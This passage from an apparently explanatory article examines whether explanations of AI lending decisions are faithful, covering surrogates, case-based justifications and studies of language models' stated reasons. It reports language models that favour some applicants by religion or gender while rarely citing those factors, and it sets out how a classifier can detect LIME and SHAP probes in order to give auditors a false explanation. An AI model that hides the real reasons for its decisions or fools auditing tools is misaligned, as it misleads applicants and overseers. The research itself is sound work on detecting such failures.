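| Why is granting the loan better? | Of 40 earlier victims, 38 repaid. | What happened to past borrowers |

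An answer to one of these questions is usually false as an answer to another. For example, it would be wrong to write that the classifier approved the loan because earlier victims repaid. The classifier refused the loan and never used those victims' records.

The lender can usually give a true reason for a flag, because it can see how its own second system works. It knows much less about why the classifier made its prediction. Models that agree on a prediction often rely on different features, and language models' explanations leave out factors that changed their decisions. Several checks can expose a false explanation, but none can prove that an explanation is true.

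### Five ways to give a false reason

A surrogate produces a list of features even when it fits the prediction badly. In the earlier example, the classifier predicts repayment only when an applicant's income and loan are in the same currency. With a wide neighbourhood, LIME gives both currencies a weight of about zero. If the officer's screen leaves out the poor fit and lists the small weights that remain, such as one for age, the officer will think that age mattered and the currencies didn't. *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems* (Nugent and Cunningham, 2005) cites an early measurement of how much a simpler copy can lose. When a researcher copied a combination of models with a simpler one, the copy kept only 60% of the improvement gained by combining them.

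Past cases can also be mistaken for the model's reasons. The lender might tell an applicant, "We refused you because these four borrowers defaulted," but most classifiers don't look up individual borrowers when they make a prediction. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, describe a twin system, in which a neural network makes the predictions and a separate case-based module supplies the examples. The module weights each feature by its importance to the network, so that the examples reflect what the network has learned. If the weights are inaccurate, the four borrowers may resemble the applicant in ways that didn't affect the network's prediction.

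Sometimes a system picks cases because they agree with the prediction. Nugent and Cunningham wrote that they would ideally show users "cases that reinforce the black box's prediction". Suppose the classifier predicts repayment, but seven of the ten most similar borrowers defaulted. A system that looks only for cases that agree will show the loan officer the three who repaid. Their records are accurate, but they give a false picture of how similar borrowers behaved.

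The reason for an override can be recorded as if it were the model's own reason. If the file on the identity theft victim contains only "approved" and "earlier victims repaid", an auditor may conclude that the classifier handles identity theft well. The vendor then has no reason to fix the classifier, and another lender that buys it without the second system will keep refusing victims.

Finally, the lender might give a language model the application and the word "refused", and ask it to explain the refusal. The language model might write that the debts are too high for the applicant's income, when the classifier relied on the postcode. The language model can't inspect the classifier, so it can only guess, but the guess may read like a report of what the classifier did.

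### Justifications and explanations

Peters and colleagues use past cases to argue for a classifier's predictions. They call these arguments justifications rather than explanations because they construct them without access to the model. An explanation describes how the model behaves, whereas a justification sets out the assumptions under which a prediction can be defended. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their method justifies wrong predictions as well as right ones.

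Keane and Kenny describe an older version of the distinction, between how a system reached its answer and why the answer is good. Under this distinction, the 38 victims who repaid would justify the override even if the second system had never used their records and had chosen the override at random.

The distinction has legal consequences in the United States, where a lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that the official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The US consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but this requirement still applies. One purpose of the notices is to discourage discrimination, and they couldn't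 do that if a lender could replace the real reason with a more respectable one.

A justification from past cases therefore can't replace the classifier's reasons in such a notice. But if the second system had turned an approval into a refusal, its calculation would have been part of the decision, and the notice would presumably have to name the features that linked the applicant to past defaulters.

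### The case against case-based explanation

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues that designers shouldn't explain a prediction with similar training cases unless the model is a nearest-neighbour system or something close to it. One of Dodge's examples reads, "The training set contained 10 individuals identical to Iliana; 6 of them reoffended (60%)." Dodge gives four arguments against such explanations:

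- People seem to dislike them. In two studies that compared four styles of explanation, one of them by Dodge and colleagues, case-based explanations came out worst. Some participants thought that the matching cases were too few, or too evenly split, to justify the decision.
- Distance is a poor guide to meaning. A small difference between two people may change the prediction near the model's decision boundary but not far from it. If the data lacks important features, two people who look close may really be very different.
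- The evidence is too weak for the claim and can even contradict it. For 16% of the test cases in the study by Dodge and colleagues, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the predicted outcome.
- They require training data that the designer can still access and is allowed to show. Even anonymised records may contain enough detail to identify someone.

Dodge's strongest objection is that these explanations misrepresent the model. In an interview quoted in the paper, Dodge says that a designer who explains a classifier as if it worked by similarity is "lying to people".

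The explanation given with a flag can be true. Dodge accepts that past cases are a sound explanation of a nearest-neighbour system, and the Interpretable Confidence Measure (ICM) is such a system. If it flags a prediction because seven of the ten nearest borrowers had a different outcome, those ten borrowers are the reason for the flag. The contradictions that Dodge found are also useful here, because when fewer than half of the matching people had the predicted outcome, their cases explain the prediction badly but are a reasonable ground for doubting it. A flag is also a weaker claim than a prediction, since it means only that someone should check.

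The reply leaves some problems unsolved. Similar borrowers may be the true cause of a flag and still be poor evidence of a mistake if the distance measure ignored something important. The privacy problem also remains. An override needs stronger evidence than a flag because it is a stronger claim.

The reply also doesn't cover every system that displays past cases. Johnsen and colleagues' system retrieves a network's earlier mistakes after another detector has flagged a prediction, so those mistakes illustrate the flag but didn't cause it. PCNN does use the retrieved images when it changes a prediction, but the change seems to depend mostly on what its comparator learned in training and only in small part on the images displayed.

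### Models that agree for different reasons

If a readable model makes the same prediction as the classifier, the lender might assume that both predictions are based on the same features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, March 2026) tested this assumption on 24 datasets. The study trained one logistic regression and four models built from decision trees on each dataset, and kept only the test cases on which all five agreed. It then used SHAP to rank the features by their contribution to each prediction, and compared the rankings of every pair of models.

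In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the correlation between the two rankings of feature importance was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models but only 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Most pairs (76.8%) disagreed about at least one of the three most important features. For defendants whom both kinds of model rated as likely to reoffend, one tree-based model relied most on earlier convictions and the logistic regression on age.

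Given these results, each explanation could still be true of its own model, but it becomes false when the lender presents it as the explanation of another. Models that agree on some labels can still have different scores and behave differently on other cases. All five models agreed on only 68.3% of test cases on average.

A dishonest lender could choose whichever model had the more acceptable explanation. On a dataset about income, for example, sex was consistently among the three most important features for the logistic regression but not for the tree-based model. Shanklin and colleagues cite research which found that ambiguity in such explanations lets providers select ones that are difficult to contest.

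A vendor could also build a classifier that makes LIME give a false explanation. Many of LIME's altered applications look unlike real ones, so the classifier could detect them. It would decide real applications by postcode and altered ones by income, and LIME would then report income as the main reason. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on both LIME and SHAP in 2020. A fidelity score wouldn't reveal it, because the surrogate would closely match the classifier's outputs on the altered applications.

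Explanations can also be misleading even when their examples did influence the model. *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) tested four methods for finding the training examples that most influenced a prediction. With a model that distinguished dogs from fish, three of the methods kept returning the same few ambiguous images for many different predictions. Similarly, one unusual borrower who defaulted might be given as the reason for hundreds of unrelated loan refusals. That borrower's record may well have affected the classifier, but a reader can learn little from it about any particular applicant.

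The fourth method plays down such outliers, and its examples looked more relevant. When each method gave five examples, the fourth method's had an average similarity of 0.76 to the image in question, compared with 0.52 for a standard method called influence functions. But in a test on text messages, its examples were less faithful to what the model had learned. Nematov and colleagues planted rules in the messages, such as "all French messages are spam", and checked that the model had learned them. Only 30% of the fourth method's examples involved the relevant rule, compared with 80% for influence functions.

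### Do language models give their real reasons?

A language model that makes a decision can also write the explanation for it, but it does so in a separate computation, after it has produced the answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever led to the answer. The model could instead construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

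Researchers can test whether an explanation is false without access to the model's internals. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the basic method, which is to change one thing in the input, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the explanation mentions it.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) applied a test of this kind to loan approvals. Seven models from 2025 were given pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, such as gender, religion or tone of writing. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with a majority religion. When the decision differed within a pair, the model cited religion as a factor only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as a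 decisive problem in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

Five of the seven models favoured women by an average of 1.7 to 2.8 points over up to 2,500 applications, and they usually didn't give gender as a reason. The researchers collected only one answer for each version, so a difference between two versions of one application could be due to chance. Their method can find only the factors that another language model suggests testing. When they planted secret biases in a model, the method detected 85% of them.

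Stated reasons still contain information that helps an observer predict what a model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 18 models judged cases such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without seeing its explanation of the first answer. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

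But explanations that are useful on average can still be badly wrong about a particular case. Roughly 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

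Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried the opposite test by supplying what the model had named as missing. Small open models chose between several candidates, such as films, and named a fact missing from a rejected candidate's profile. Rastogi added a sentence with that kind of fact and asked again. In the largest experiment's first group of three models, the added sentence caused a switch to the rejected candidate more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. When only one of the two sentences caused a switch, it was the relevant one 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. The result didn't clearly hold for three other models, or when the first three chose from six candidates instead of four.

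Rastogi's clearest result is that, with six candidates, adding an irrelevant sentence to the rejected candidate's profile changed the model's choice more often than adding it to the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned. Anyone who edits an application to test a stated reason therefore needs to try irrelevant edits too. Some false reasons are much easier to catch. In about 32% of the specific rejections in an early trial, the model's explanation listed a fact as missing when the profile contained it. A lender could often catch that kind of error by searching the application.

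Bigger models may explain their answers better, but the evidence is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested explanations in which a model makes an edit to a text that is intended to change its own answer. The edit changed the answer 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that explanations improved with size in two families of open models, but it found no clear trend among commercial ones.

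These tests also have limits. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking for an explanation may change the model's decision, so a lender should test the model with the same request it uses in practice. If an explanation omits a factor that changed the decision, the omission doesn't show whether the model ignored that factor while writing the explanation or used it without naming it.

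### Reporting fidelity or giving no explanation

The lender should report how well a surrogate matches the black box whenever it shows the surrogate's explanation, but a single measure can miss large differences between the two. In *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, White (2026) built a surrogate for classifiers that give each item several labels. Its scores ranked the classifiers' labels well, with an AUROC of at least 0.90 for every combination of dataset and classifier. For one classifier of genetic data, the AUROC was 0.956, but the classifier had assigned only 24.5% of the labels that the surrogate assigned. White also measured the match on the data used to fit the surrogate, which tends to make it look better than it would on new cases.

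The choice of test also matters. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three common tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The first test checks whether the explanation predicts how the score responds to changes, the second checks whether the cited features are enough by themselves to support the prediction, and the third measures how far the score falls without those features.

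A lender can know exactly how a model works and still struggle to name the main reasons for a decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. One method, proposed by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, would assign 2 of the 4 joint points to each factor, so a notice with two reasons would list the late payments and the inquiries. Yet changing either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the figure for credit use was a recording error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

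Another option is to withhold an explanation when its reliability falls below a threshold. Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the agreement between the rankings of several models that make the same prediction, and not presenting any single explanation as definitive when the average is below 0.5. In a test, a model left out of the average agreed with the others 89.2% of the time when the average was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5.

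This can suppress true explanations, because an accurate account of the lender's classifier remains accurate even if other models' explanations differ. It can also let false ones through if the classifier differs from the other models. A fidelity threshold can pass a wrong prediction because its explanation is true, as with the classifier that refuses everyone from one postcode. A US lender can't stay silent about a refusal, so if it can't explain the classifier's decision reliably, it may have to use a more readable model for those decisions.

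### Showing contrary cases and removing cited ones

To avoid choosing only past cases that agree with its conclusion, the system can always show the nearest case with a different outcome. It should also show how many of the nearest cases had each outcome. If nine of the ten most similar borrowers repaid, showing only one who repaid and one who defaulted makes the evidence look evenly divided.

Contrary cases can't help if the case base has no good ones. It may not include a past borrower with a secure job from the postcode with the closed factory, and the trust score's filter may have removed the earlier victim of identity theft as an outlier. Contrary cases also don't show how the classifier reached its prediction.

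The lender can also delete the cited cases from the case base and see whether the output changes. The classifier's prediction will stay the same, which confirms that the classifier didn't use them to make the prediction. They may still have influenced its training, but the vendor would have to retrain it without them to find out.

The same check can wrongly reject a true reason for a flag. Suppose ICM finds three borrowers who repaid and seven who defaulted, which gives a value of −0.4. If the lender deletes one defaulter, the eleventh-nearest borrower replaces them. Even if that borrower repaid, the value rises only to −0.2 and the flag remains, although the deleted case contributed to it. The lender therefore needs to remove cases in groups.

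*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studies the same problem in decisions with fixed rules. In one example, a family applying for US public housing has too many assets and owns a home, either of which is enough for a refusal. A language model explains the refusal by saying that the assets are above the limit. This is true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home. A removal check would not count the assets as a reason, because the family would be refused even if they were below the limit.

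Arunkumar tested 20 language models on refusals under seven sets of rules. Even when an explanation fully covered at least one true reason, correcting everything it cited couldn't reverse the refusal 37% of the time. Explanations from the most advanced models did much better, making a reversal possible for 92% to 99% of the refusals with several reasons. Language models asked to judge whether the reasons were correct approved nearly all of the explanations, but a strong judge could spot the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

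Removing cases is more informative when a language model's prompt includes past cases, since they can directly affect its answer. But the answer may also change by chance, as it sometimes did when Yao and colleagues asked again. The lender should therefore run the request several times each with the cited cases, without them, and with some other cases removed instead.

### Naming the source of each statement

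The simplest protection is to identify which system produced each statement. The officer's screen for the victim of identity theft could read:

- Classifier: "Will default, 0.90. Reasons not available."
- Past-case check: "Flagged. Of the ten most similar borrowers, eight repaid."
- Override rule: "Grant the loan. Of 40 earlier victims of identity theft, 38 repaid."

This keeps readers from mistaking the reason for the override for the classifier's own reason, but a correctly labelled statement can still be false. The past-case check might report eight repayments because someone recorded two defaults as repayments. Labels also get lost when an officer summarises the screen in a letter, or when a language model combines the three entries into one paragraph. A fixed template that inserts the counts into a sentence reads less smoothly, but it can't add a reason that none of the systems used.
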